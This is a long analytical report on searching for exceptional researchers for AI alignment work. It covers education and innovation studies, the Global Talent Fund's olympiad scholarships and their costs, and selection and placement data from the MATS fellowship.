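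Toivanen and Väänänen estimate that there was one extra patent for every three people who took a master's degree in engineering because a university was nearby. This is about two and a half times what a simple comparison of engineers with other people would suggest. They infer that Finland's three new universities attracted unusually inventive people who would otherwise have done something else. In a later summary, *Does education lead to more innovation?* (2013), they write that Finns would have had 20 percent fewer US patents without them.

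If that is right, these people come closer to the definition of lost Einsteins than anyone else in the experiments. But the estimate is fragile because it rests on small numbers. Once Toivanen and Väänänen account for fathers' education, being born 100 kilometres nearer to a university goes with about 16 more engineers and five more patents per 10,000 people. Dividing five by 16 gives the one patent for every three engineers. If two or three of those five patents came from something else about living near a university town, such as firms that did a lot of research, the effect of the degree would fall by about half. The economists warn that this could have happened. With fathers' education included, distance also predicts who became an engineer less reliably than economists usually require to trust this method.

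A simpler comparison also suggests an effect. In the province around Oulu, 0.04 percent of people who turned 18 in the nine years before the university opened became inventors, compared with 0.19 percent of those who turned 18 in the nine years after. In the Helsinki region, which had a technical university throughout, the share rose from 0.18 to 0.27 percent. Oulu's gain was larger even though its share of engineers rose by less. Engineering degrees may have made more difference where they had been rare, or the north may have been catching up for other reasons. The universities probably created some inventors, but 20 percent is a rough guess at how many.

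Italy's experience suggests that training more technical graduates does not always increase invention. *Scientific Education and Innovation* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2017) examines a change in who could enrol in Italian STEM degrees. The degrees changed the kinds of things people patented and helped some graduates into senior posts where they were more involved in innovation. But some of the higher achievers used their degrees to move into different occupations.

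### An hour with a scientist

Chetty and colleagues left open whether any programme could imitate the effect of growing up among inventors. A French trial tested a very short programme. The L'Oréal Foundation, a charity set up by the cosmetics company, sends women who work in science into schools for one hour to talk about their jobs and show two short videos about stereotypes. Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023) evaluated the visits in *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?*, with some funding from the foundation. They recruited 98 high schools in the Paris region, with 19,451 pupils, and randomly chose half of the classes to get a visit.

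The visits raised the share of girls specialising in science in their last year who went on to a selective STEM course from 11.0 to 14.1 percent, or about one extra girl for every two classes. The effect was concentrated among girls who were already good at maths, which is encouraging for efforts to reach exceptional pupils. The visits had no clear effect on boys, although the difference between boys and girls could be due to chance.

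Most of the girls who changed their minds would have gone to university anyway. The share who took any STEM course rose by two percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and fewer girls chose non-selective courses in biology and earth science. So the visits may have changed which science the girls studied more than whether they studied science.

The visits did not change which subjects 15- and 16-year-olds chose for the next year, although they improved these pupils' opinion of scientific careers. Pupils' enjoyment of science did not change in either age group. In both groups, more pupils agreed after the visit that women do not really like science, apparently because they had just learned how few women work in it and were looking for an explanation.

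Of the 56 women who visited schools, 35 worked for L'Oréal and 21 were doctoral students or young researchers. The L'Oréal employees had a significantly greater effect on girls' choice of selective courses. The women chose which schools to visit, so this comparison is less reliable than the main result. But Breda and colleagues also found that the employees did more to improve girls' opinion of jobs in science. If an alignment group sent its doctoral students into schools, the visits might therefore have less effect than the group hoped.

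Breda and colleagues followed the pupils only until the next academic year. The change in attitudes showed no sign of fading in the first six months, but selective science courses in France are hard, and some of the girls may have dropped out. If they stayed, three extra students per hundred girls is an impressive result for a one-hour intervention.

### Why trials miss exceptional research

All these studies measured outcomes such as places in gifted classes, degrees and patents, which are easier to count than exceptional research because they are fairly common and most come early enough for economists to observe. A programme can increase them without producing any outstanding researchers. In the Finnish data, 60 percent of the inventors had only one patent in nine years.

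Counting outstanding researchers directly would not solve this, because they are too rare. Suppose that 1 in 50 of the pupils in a trial would do outstanding research without extra support, and that a very good programme would double this to 1 in 25. With 100 pupils in each group, there would be, on average, two outstanding researchers without support and four with it. In about a quarter of such trials, chance would leave the supported group with no more outstanding researchers than the other group.

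A standard formula gives the number of pupils needed. Let *p* be the share who succeed without support and *q* the share who succeed with it. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

pupils. With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.04, this is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 in each group and 2,280 altogether. The total grows quickly as success gets rarer:

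| Succeed without support | Succeed with support | Pupils needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 390 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 25 | 2,280 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 4,630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 47,000 |

A trial with 2,280 pupils would be large enough only if about 1 in 50 of them succeeded, which is about the rate at which IMO gold medallists have won major scientific prizes. Only 4,710 people competed at the IMO in the twenty years that Agarwal and Gaule studied, so a trial of that size would have needed every new contestant in the world for almost ten years. The summer programmes had nearly 2,280 pupils, but although they were very able, nobody would expect 1 in 50 of them to do work of that standard. The last row of the table is probably more realistic for them.

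These totals also apply only if everyone offered support accepts it. If only about half do, as with Agarwal and Gaule's free advanced course, the share of successes rises from 2 percent to 3 percent instead of 4 percent, and the trial needs about 7,600 pupils. The results would also take a long time. The Finns in Toivanen and Väänänen's study were between 25 and 64 when they made the inventions they patented, so a trial that started with teenagers today could hardly measure outstanding research before the 2040s.

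Finland's records cover a whole country, so they include enough people to study later outcomes, but there was no lottery, and the trials that did use lotteries were too small. For the foreseeable future, anyone deciding whether to fund a talent search will have to estimate later outcomes from early ones. They could overestimate the benefits if people who take a science degree only because of a programme are less committed than other graduates, or underestimate them if, as Toivanen and Väänänen believe, those people are more inventive.

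### Which approach has the best evidence

Testing every child has the strongest causal support. The effect was large, it appeared when the programme started and disappeared when it ended, and the IQ tests directly measured what the district was looking for. It is therefore fairly safe to believe that someone can find able people whom the usual system misses, which is one of the claims talent search depends on. But the evidence comes from one district and concerns a level of ability that is common among researchers.

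The evidence that support changes what people go on to do is weaker. The French visits had the largest randomised trial and the clearest statistical result, but the girls had only just started university when it ended. The evidence on teaching is messier, but the outcomes it measures are much closer to doing research. A funder who cares about final results should probably put more weight on teaching, and especially on access to a good university, because the Florida, summer-programme and Finnish results all suggest that the stage when able young people decide where and what to study is important. Many of them already had the ability and the interest, but nobody had told them to apply, or the nearest place to study was too far away.

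Such obstacles are likely to be larger in poorer countries, but so are obstacles that a week of advice cannot remove. The American, French, Finnish and Italian pupils in these studies all lived in countries with many universities and publicly funded schools. A teenager in a poorer country who learns that she should apply to MIT still has to pay for the entrance tests and the flight.

Programmes for such pupils could add to the evidence at little cost. Most have more good applicants than places, and choosing between applicants near the cutoff is partly guesswork. A fund could draw lots among the applicants it cannot tell apart and stay in touch with both winners and losers. One fund would take decades to learn much about exceptional research this way, but it could find out within a few years whether its money was producing additional researchers.

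## Scholarship programmes for olympiad medallists

Agarwal and Gaule acted on their findings by founding a charity, the Global Talent Fund, in 2023. Its main programme pays for olympiad medallists to take a first degree at a university they could not otherwise afford. The fund has had little trouble finding brilliant teenagers who want its help. It is much less clear how many additional researchers it will produce, because none of its scholars has graduated yet and many of them might have become researchers without it.

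### How the fund chooses and pays its scholars

The programme's name, BIG, first stood for "Backing Invisible Geniuses" and now stands for "Backing Ingenuity for Growth". Applicants need a medal from the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad or from one of the international olympiads in mathematics, physics, informatics, biology and chemistry. Almost half of the IMO contestants in *Invisible Geniuses* won a medal. A bronze is often enough, but some colleges ask for more. For 2025 entry, St John's College, Oxford, did not accept bronze medals from the biology, chemistry or girls' contests, according to its *Notes for Applicants*.

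The University of Warwick's *GTF BIG (Backing Invisible Geniuses) Scholarship Programme* offers six scholarships to students starting in 2026. Each covers full tuition for three years and £13,000 a year for living costs, and GTF adds £2,000 a year for travel and education. Scholars also get mentors, internships and research placements. Applicants must count as overseas students, show financial need, and already hold an offer of a place.

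Other partners adjust the award to the family's means. St John's College, Cambridge, announced two scholarships in *New scholarships launched for Olympiad medallists to study at Cambridge*. The living allowance of £13,550 a year is means-tested. The college and the fund choose the scholars from students the college has already admitted. The college manages the money, and the fund contributes to it.

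Selection takes little work under this arrangement, because the olympiads and the universities have already done most of the testing. But medallists have to apply to Oxford or Cambridge before knowing whether anyone will pay. Cost had deterred many contestants in the 2019 IMO survey from applying to American universities. A scholarship awarded after a university's offer helps such people only if they hear about it early enough to apply to the university anyway.

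### Who the scholars are

The first 30 scholars started in 2024 and another 47 in 2025. According to XTX Markets (2026), the trading firm that pays for most of the programme, they come from 32 countries, and more than 80 percent are at Oxford or Cambridge. The others are at Imperial College London, Warwick, Bristol, Edinburgh, and two French institutions, the École Polytechnique and the École Normale Supérieure.

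The firm also reports that about one in four of the world's recent IMO gold medallists have applied to the programme or joined it. That figure includes applicants who did not get a scholarship, but it is still a high share for a three-year-old charity. At Trinity College, Cambridge, one in three of the mathematics students who started in 2025 are BIG scholars. Trinity's places are limited, so some of these scholars probably displaced other very good students.

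The programme selects more by family income than by national income. One of the two scholarships at St John's, Cambridge, is only for students from central and eastern Europe, including Poland, Estonia and the Czech Republic, which are now high-income countries. Few families there could afford British overseas fees, but a gifted Pole can study mathematics well and cheaply in Warsaw. Losses in the olympiad records were largest in low-income countries, where there is often no such alternative. A scholarship for a student from one of those countries is therefore more likely to change what the student does.

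### What a scholarship costs

In April 2026 XTX Markets committed $40 million to the fund, its largest single grant to date. The money is meant to support 150 new scholars, 50 a year for three years. That works out to at most about $267,000 per scholar, since the grant also has to pay for olympiad training in dozens of countries and for research on talent, including postdoctoral fellowships, a summer school and an annual conference in London.

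University prices give a lower figure. In an interview with CERGE-EI, an economics institute in Prague, Gaule said tuition at places such as Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial can be more than £40,000 a year. With tuition at £40,000 a year and Warwick's £15,000 a year for living costs and travel, three years cost £165,000, or about $220,000 at $1.33 to the pound. If the fund paid this full price for all 150 scholars, it would have about $7 million left for everything else.

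The fund probably pays less than the full price, because colleges share the cost. Its tax return for 2024 lists $407,000 in grants for BIG. A sister charity, the Global Talent Lab, gave another $2.38 million before it merged into the fund that September, according to its final return (both returns are on the website Siviq). These grants total $2.79 million, or $93,000 for each of the 30 scholars who started that year. Running the programme cost roughly another $18,000 per scholar.

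| Basis | Cost per scholar |
|---|---|
| XTX's $40 million divided by 150 scholars | $267,000 |
| Three years at £40,000 tuition and £15,000 for other costs | $220,000 |
| The two charities' BIG grants in 2024, divided by 30 scholars | $93,000 |

The tax returns do not show how many years of study the 2024 grants covered. The grants exceeded the full price of one year, about $73,000, so they probably paid for more than the first year. If they covered whole degrees, universities and other donors were paying more than half the bill.

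The $93,000 figure matters to a donor who wants to know how far a gift to the fund will go. The $220,000 figure is fairer for comparing talent search with other ways of getting researchers, since somebody has to pay the difference. Even $220,000 is modest compared with the cost of a research career, but it pays for only a first degree.

### Ervin Macić

Ervin Macić, one of the first 30 scholars, comes close to the kind of person that people searching for alignment talent would hope to find. He is from Bosnia and Herzegovina and won bronze medals at the IMO in 2021 and 2023. The Economist reported in September 2025 that he had hoped to work on AI safety but could not afford Oxford. He began a degree in mathematics and computer science there in October 2024 with a BIG scholarship.

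According to Macić's CV, he attended a two-week alignment research bootcamp in Oxford in January 2025, three months after he arrived. He built a small language model there and practised examining the inner workings of such models and training them on human feedback. He also earned a distinction in his degree course, ranking 11th of 51 students.

In March 2025 he went to an event run by Citadel, an American hedge fund, and came first in its engineering competition and second in its trading competition, out of ten teams. Attending an event for a few days is weak evidence of his plans, and he does not finish his degree until June 2027. But trading firms, including XTX itself, compete hard for people like him and can pay far more than most research groups. Neither Warwick nor St John's, Cambridge, lists a career in research as a condition of the scholarship, and XTX's founder, Alex Gerko, hopes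 that medallists will start companies as well as make discoveries.

Macić's talent had already been partly recognised before he went to Oxford. He had spent a year studying computer science at the University of Sarajevo, where he was top of his class, and he had a job in AI research at a local company. He had also worked on a system that monitors cattle with cameras and weighing scales. Without a scholarship he might well have become a good engineer in Sarajevo, or won a funded place on a graduate course abroad a few years later. At Oxford he had earlier contact with people who work on alignment, which would have been much harder to get in Bosnia.

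It isn't certain that he needed this scholarship either. His CV also lists a 2024 undergraduate scholarship from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. The two awards may have covered different costs, or either might have been enough on its own. If both funders counted him as an additional student, their combined total would include him twice.

Macić's case is also a small reason to worry less about what the home country loses. He has lectured at the training camp for Bosnia's IMO team since 2022, and he proposed three of the six problems for its 2024 selection test. His CV still lists this work as current.

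### Searching before the medals

Olympiad medals are a good sign of ability, but most outstanding scientists never won one. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal et al.) reports that medallists made up 5 percent of the winners of major science prizes and 13 percent of the winners of mathematics prizes, which are large shares for such a small group. A programme that gave every medallist a scholarship would still have missed 95 percent of the science prizewinners, including many from rich countries who had no interest in contests or whose talent developed later.

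The Global Talent Fund tries to reach some people earlier by paying for olympiad training. fundsforNGOs lists its 2026 grants at $20,000 to $50,000 each, for training camps, competitions and other talent development. These grants could help someone like Kevin, the boy from Mindanao who lived days away from his national training camp. The full price of one BIG scholarship would pay for four to eleven of them.

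The fund's early spending leaned towards scholarships. In 2024 it gave $443,000 to organisations that find and teach talented school pupils. Its tax return shows total spending of $72,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $32,000 in South Asia, compared with $462,000 in Europe, where the scholars study. The African total was slightly less than the cost of supporting one scholar for a year. These figures predate the XTX commitment, which is meant to expand the training work. The fund now says it works with people in more than 50 countries.

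Scholarships are a good place to start because a medallist with an offer from Cambridge is much more likely to become a researcher than a twelve-year-old at a new training camp, and will be ready sooner. But a programme that waits for medals can prevent almost none of the loss at the extensive margin, where Tabarrok thinks most of it occurs. The camps could easily be the better use of the money if even a few children a year became researchers because of them instead of leaving mathematics, but nobody has yet measured whether this happens.

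National Math Stars, an American programme, looks for children with one-in-a-thousand mathematical talent, rather than medallists, and gives them mentors and guidance. The Global Talent Fund (2025) reports that the programme grew from a pilot with 12 families to 400 pupils in two years, choosing from more than 6,000 applicants. One in a thousand is a little over three SDs above the mean. Roughly four million children are born in the United States each year, so about 4,000 in every year group should meet that standard, ten times as many as the programme has in total.

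National Math Stars relies on families to apply, which may limit whom it finds. In the Florida district that tested every child, parents and teachers had overlooked about half of the disadvantaged children with IQs of at least 130. Children whose parents don't look for such programmes are the most likely to be lost, and a programme that requires an application will tend to miss them again.

The Martingale Foundation, a British charity, supports students at a later stage, paying for master's degrees and doctorates for those from low-income homes. It does not require medals, so it can reach people who discovered mathematics at university. XTX gave it £12.5 million to start in 2022. The foundation says XTX has since added £10.5 million to support more than 100 further scholarships, or less than £105,000 (about $140,000) each. Its AI scholarships, funded by Google DeepMind, had 16 applicants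 for every place in their first year.

Supporting graduate students suits a field that wants researchers soon, because a doctoral student is already doing research, whereas a BIG scholar has to finish a first degree and could then choose a career outside research. But Martingale's students already live in Britain and have reached the end of a degree, and many of the people Agarwal and Gaule worry about never get that far.

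### How many would have become researchers anyway

The first BIG scholars will finish three-year degrees in the summer of 2027, and those who go on to a doctorate will mostly complete it in the early 2030s. For now the evidence is about what they do as students. Some have taken internships in London, one group did AI research across 11 time zones, and another project, in Bonn, was on twin primes. These activities are promising, but very able students at Oxford and Cambridge often do such things, with or without a scholarship.

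The fund has not published a comparison with similar medallists who got no scholarship. In the 2019 survey, which took place before BIG existed, half of the contestants from developing countries were studying abroad. If the scholars are like them, a rough estimate is that half would have gone abroad without the fund, and each additional student abroad costs about $440,000 instead of $220,000. The share could be lower because the fund chooses people who need money, or higher because people with offers from Oxford are strong candidates for other scholarships. The fund could learn a lot by asking unsuccessful applicants where they ended up.

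Studying abroad is only a means to research, and many medallists go into research anyway. Among the top olympiad performers of 2000, 53 percent of those from poorer countries earned a doctorate in some field, compared with 64 percent of those from rich countries. If scholarships closed that gap completely, a hundred of them would cost $22 million and produce 11 additional doctorates, at $2 million each. The gap in mathematics doctorates between low-income and rich countries is wider, at about 15 percentage points, so closing it would cost about $1.5 million for each additional mathematician.

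That calculation treats all doctorates as equal. The best argument for the scholarships is that they may also improve the work of people who would have become researchers anyway. If a scholarship doubled the research output of everyone who took a doctorate, the 64 doctorates would be equivalent to 128 without scholarships, 75 more than the original 53. The cost would then fall to about $290,000 for the equivalent of one additional researcher. The programme's value therefore depends much more on whether a place at Cambridge improves people's research than on whether it leads more of them to become researchers.

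In the founders' own migration study, academic mathematicians who moved to the United States received far more citations than those who stayed at home, but those who moved to the United Kingdom, where BIG sends most of its scholars, did not. The study recorded where people worked, not where they took their first degree, and a Cambridge graduate can go on to a doctorate at Princeton. Even so, the large American gains may not apply to a British undergraduate course.

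The cost per alignment researcher is higher, since most scholars will choose something else. If one in 20 went into alignment, the 150 scholarships that XTX is supporting would give the field seven or eight people, at a full cost of $4.4 million each. Not all of that should be counted as spending on alignment, because the other 142 or so scholars would be doing useful work elsewhere. Still, a funder who cares mainly about alignment should probably let others pay for the degrees and concentrate on reaching the scholars once they arrive. A two-week bootcamp costs very little compared with three years at Oxford, and one was the first alignment training listed on Macić's CV.

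## Where alignment research finds its people and whom it misses

A BIG scholar who decides to work on alignment still has to get into a field that already turns most applicants away. In 2026, about 2,200 people applied for some 120 places on its best-known fellowship. A wider search therefore has to find people who are more able than the applicants fellowships now reject, or who can do something those applicants can't, and someone has to have time to train them.

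### The size of the field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 worked in governance, advocacy and other non-technical jobs, up from 100. The figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. AI safety also includes work outside alignment research, such as security and testing models for dangerous abilities.

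One estimate of how many people work on AI safety is the sum of estimates for individual organisations. Readers objected that it leaves out academics and Chinese researchers who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. It also overcounts in places. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other, and a Cambridge centre is listed with 25 people, although someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them should count. The omissions probably matter more, and the true number could easily be twice the estimate.

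Most of these people run experiments on existing AI models. Only about a dozen of the 620 technical staff at active organisations work for groups listed as theoretical or as "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason. MIRI's ten technical researchers were in that category until 2024. Some theorists work in other groups, but little of the field's growth seems to have been in the kind of work for which Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen want exceptional people.

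### The usual way in

A typical newcomer takes an introductory course, often from the training organisation BlueDot, and perhaps a technical bootcamp like the one Macić attended. They then do a research fellowship of about three months with an experienced mentor before getting a job. The best-known fellowship, which also publishes the most data, is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security). It places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in Berkeley, in London or remotely.

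MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) follows the people who applied for that summer:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Made at least one mentor group's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did the first screening and then scored the remaining applications for research, technical and soft skills. Mentors made the final choices.

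Other programmes are harder to get into. The Pivotal fellowship accepts about 3 percent of its applicants and says similar programmes accept 1 to 5 percent. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) found that many programmes accept fewer than 3 percent. Zurek still expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026.

These low acceptance rates exaggerate how many people the field shuts out, because many applicants must be applying to several programmes. If every programme took 3 percent, 2,000 fellows would mean about 67,000 applications, and surely fewer people than that are trying to enter so small a field. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), about a quarter of that summer's applicants had applied to MATS before. Someone with an independent 3 percent chance at each of ten programmes would have a 26 percent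 chance of getting into at least one.

Nearly all MATS applicants have been to university. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports that in the intake before summer 2026, 36 percent of applicants were educated to master's level and 28 percent to doctoral level, while only 2 percent had not been to college. So the fellowships search among people whom an education system has already found and trained. None of MATS's main findings concerns which countries its applicants come from, which is the first thing someone searching for talent would want to know.

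### Where the fellows go

Most people who finish a good fellowship seem to stay in the field. MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that about 10 percent have co-founded an organisation. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships and also put the share at about 80 percent. Clay calls this preliminary because it relied on AI tools and quick judgements about what counts as safety work. The profiles also came from people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which people who have left the field have less reason to do.

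Results for the first few months were less encouraging in an older MATS follow-up. Of the people who stayed on for an extension after a 2024 programme, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and 17 percent had no job.

The 80 percent figure cannot hold for everyone who finishes a fellowship in 2026 unless the field is growing far faster than it used to. It would add at least 1,600 people in one year, more than the whole field in the 2025 count. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21 percent, or roughly 130 people, a year. Even if the count missed two-thirds of the field, that rate would add only about 400 jobs a year. Some fellows will take a second fellowship or go back to a doctorate, but many will probably not find full-time safety work. Zurek also suspects that fewer people stay after short or remote programmes.

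A fellowship is cheap compared with a degree. According to MATS, a fellow in summer 2026 got a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager. If the total is $50,000, 80 of every 100 fellows go on to work in the field, and half of those would have done so anyway, each additional researcher costs $125,000. The corresponding figure for BIG scholarships was $4.4 million. The fellowship figure is lower mainly because fellows have already paid for their education and chosen their field.

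The guess that half would have got there anyway could be far off. Clay lists the true share as an open question, and several people who run fellowships have told Clay that they badly want to know it. In a survey of 123 alumni analysed by MATS (2026), 32 credited the programme with better research skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. These answers are a reason for caution because, although better skills add something to the field, a reference may only help one good applicant get a job that another good applicant would have done equally well.

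### How well the programmes choose

Fellowships that reject 19 out of 20 applicants are likely to miss good ones, because they mostly can't recognise ability from an application. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three successive intakes, the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings, though each comparison included fewer than 60 fellows. A coding test strongly predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings.

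These results cover only people who were good enough to get in, which makes any test look worse than it is. If a programme rejects everyone who fails the coding test, it never finds out how badly they would have done. The test may still be useful for ruling people out, though it seems nearly useless for choosing among those who pass.

MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) looked at how a few people fared after reaching the final stage in summer 2026 despite low scores on paper. Fourteen got through because of their coding tests. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had qualified in the usual way. Another 14 had failed the paper screen but had trained with Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection process. Eight of them were ranked, mostly by Nanda. The groups are tiny, and Nanda already knew the people he ranked, but the results suggest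 that someone who watches people work can find ability that a paper screen misses.

Applicants with personal connections in the field also tend to do better. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) reports that mentors ranked 19.6 percent of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 percent of the others. The gap may reflect experience rather than favouritism, since people with such referees have usually done some work in the field. However, MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) reports that in the previous intake, having such a referee did not improve predictions of a fellow's ratings once the reviewers' scores were included, though that comparison covered only 59 fellows.

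Employers rely on references even more heavily. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025 trusted a recommendation from a colleague they knew more than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". This is sensible for a small organisation that a bad hire could seriously harm, but it disadvantages a student in Accra whose professor may be right about her and has never met anyone in the field.

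### What is scarce

Leaders of alignment organisations mostly say that they lack experienced staff. In the MATS interviews, interviewees complained most about a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need hardly any supervision. The managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. MATS had hoped for a larger intake in winter 2024–25, but failed to bring in enough extra mentors and scholars, and took only 77.

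Research managers and executives are also hard to find, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026). It adds that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, so the field could recruit project managers and executive coaches for the role. Zurek describes jobs in operations and fieldbuilding that attract hundreds of applicants, but the employer considers hardly any of them suitable.

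AI safety seems to be shorter of grantmakers than of money. According to Zurek, only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work in the field, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year but leave some promising projects unfunded for lack of time. Many fellowship programmes also take fewer people than they have room for, either because they can't find enough good applicants among thousands or because they can't tell which ones are good.

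The interviews record what kinds of people existing organisations want to hire, so they can't settle whether Yudkowsky is right that exceptional people are missing. If those organisations are as bad at recognising progress as he believes, they would not know to ask for the people he has in mind.

The interviews give his view some indirect support. MATS divides researchers into Iterators, who run experiments within an established line of research, Connectors, who create new lines of research, and Amplifiers, who manage and communicate. Employers currently want Iterators most, but most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. When asked about this, John Teichman, who wrote the report, explained that one Connector founds a typical organisation and everyone else iterates. One exceptional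 person could therefore employ many of the ordinary researchers who now can't find a job, and supervise some of them.

Zurek points out that much of this evidence comes from a few organisations, especially MATS. MATS depends on a supply of promising juniors, so it has no obvious motive to say that the field has trouble absorbing them, and I see no reason to doubt the shortage of mentors.

The shortage of mentors may not last. A field that grows by 21 percent a year doubles in less than four years, and some of today's fellows will be supervising others by then. So while the shortage is a good reason not to train many more adults this year, it is a weak argument against looking for gifted fifteen-year-olds, who won't need a mentor until the 2030s. The bigger worry for them is that junior jobs may be gone by then. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior technical staff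 within two to five years.

### When a wider search would help

A programme can improve its intake by attracting more applicants or by choosing better among those it has. Suppose it scores 2,200 people and admits the top 120, and that scores and ability both follow bell curves. The average ability of those admitted, in SDs above the average applicant, is then

*r* × *i*,

where *r* is the correlation between scores and ability, and *i* is the average score of those admitted. For the top 120 of 2,200, *i* is 2.03. A correlation of 0.5 means that scores explain 25 percent of the variation in ability, which is roughly what MATS found for mentors' ratings.

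Under the same assumptions, someone 4 SDs above the average applicant would typically score 2 SDs above average and have a 68 percent chance of getting in. If the number of applicants doubled for the same 120 places, that chance would fall to 54 percent, but twice as many such people would apply.

| Programme | Average ability of fellows | One fellow at 4 SDs or so every |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 applicants, correlation 0.5 | 1.01 SD | 21 intakes |
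| 4,400 applicants, correlation 0.5 | 1.15 SD | 13 intakes |
| 2,200 applicants, correlation 0.6 | 1.22 SD | 17 intakes |

Better selection raises the quality of the average fellow more than a larger pool does, but a larger pool is the better way to raise the chance of finding someone exceptional. Doubling the pool raises the average too little for anyone to notice. This is consistent with MATS's experience, where applications rose from 878 to 1,454 between two intakes and mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10.

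But 13 intakes would take more than four years, even for a programme that runs three a year. Advertising to a broader audience is a slow way to find exceptional people. It would be quicker to recruit where another contest or institution has already gathered them, such as olympiad camps.

The calculation assumes that the new applicants are as able as the old ones and that the scores are equally fair to both. Publication record was among the most consistent predictors of mentors' ratings, and a brilliant graduate of a weak university may have no publications. A search that finds such people but puts them through the same application screen may add nothing.

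Searching for lost Einsteins also adds little if the people it finds are only as good as those the programmes already reject. In summer 2026, 678 people reached MATS's final stage and got no offer. Kidd, who helps to run MATS, wrote that many of the applicants it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, at a time when it accepted about 15 percent. A funder who wants more good researchers should start with these people, since the programmes have already identified them. Helping them can be very cheap. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers templates for rejection letters that suggest other programmes and ways to improve. Zurek suggests letting people who narrowly miss out on one fellowship go straight to the interview for another.

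### Programmes in Latin America and Africa

A few groups try to recruit people from countries that the main fellowships seldom reach. The largest in Latin America is probably the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which has about two hundred members. It runs introductory courses with BlueDot and weekly workshops in which members reproduce recent safety papers in code. A related scheme, AI Safety Argentina, gives people a mentor and a stipend for six months. Members have published work on topics such as monitoring the written reasoning of AI models, much of it in weekend contests and workshops.

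Such groups are fragile. Latin America's two best-known programmes were Condor Camp, founded by Brazilians, and a fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, and both have closed. No Latin American university appears to have a permanent laboratory for technical alignment research, so people who do well tend to leave the region. The main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), seems to have given roughly $800,000 in all, less than the full price of four BIG scholarships.

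African efforts are mostly newer and tend to focus on governance. AI Safety Nigeria teaches researchers and officials about alignment and the ways human oversight of AI can fail. The ILINA Program in Kenya and a hub at the University of Cape Town also work on AI safety. Courses like these can show whether anyone is interested. Placements would be a better measure of success, but the field in Africa is still too small for them to be very informative.

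A wider search for researchers can add useful local knowledge even if it never finds an Einstein. The safeguards on AI models often work less well in languages with little training data, and people who speak those languages are the best placed to find the failures. A team at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built a test in English and Portuguese and found that whether a model refused a harmful request could depend on which minority the request targeted.

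### What keeps people out

Distance makes every later step harder. A fellow from Lagos needs a visa for Berkeley or London unless the mentor agrees to work remotely. Governance jobs are even more restricted, because many are in Washington or Brussels, and Zurek notes that some public institutions require citizenship or a security clearance. Technical research at a charity or university has fewer such rules, so it's the more realistic aim for most people from poorer countries.

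Pay is less of a problem during a fellowship than before and after it. The autumn 2026 MATS programme pays $5,000 a month (MATS, 2026), a good income in most of the world. But applicants first have to study, build projects and fill in forms without pay, and they may be unemployed for months after the fellowship. Many people can't afford that risk. A one-year grant that included time to look for a job might change more decisions than a larger stipend for three months.

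The same programme gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, more than their living stipend. Few independent researchers could afford that, and most universities in poorer countries could not provide it. Theoretical work may suit a talent search better than experiments, partly because a gifted mathematician needs little more than time and people to talk to. MATS had 687 applicants interested in theory for summer 2026 and made offers to 36 of them.

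Mentorship is harder to provide abroad than money. The organisations MATS interviewed wanted to watch candidates for longer than three months, because it takes time to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. They also liked the idea of four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people. A regional group could run such trials with a visiting mentor, whose written assessment would give local candidates the trusted reference they lack.

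### Trainees who join AI companies

Talent search could also backfire. A person who learns how to make AI models safe also learns a good deal about how to build them, and the companies that build them pay well. If a programme finds a brilliant young researcher who goes on to make AI more capable, that researcher's work may shorten the time left to solve alignment.

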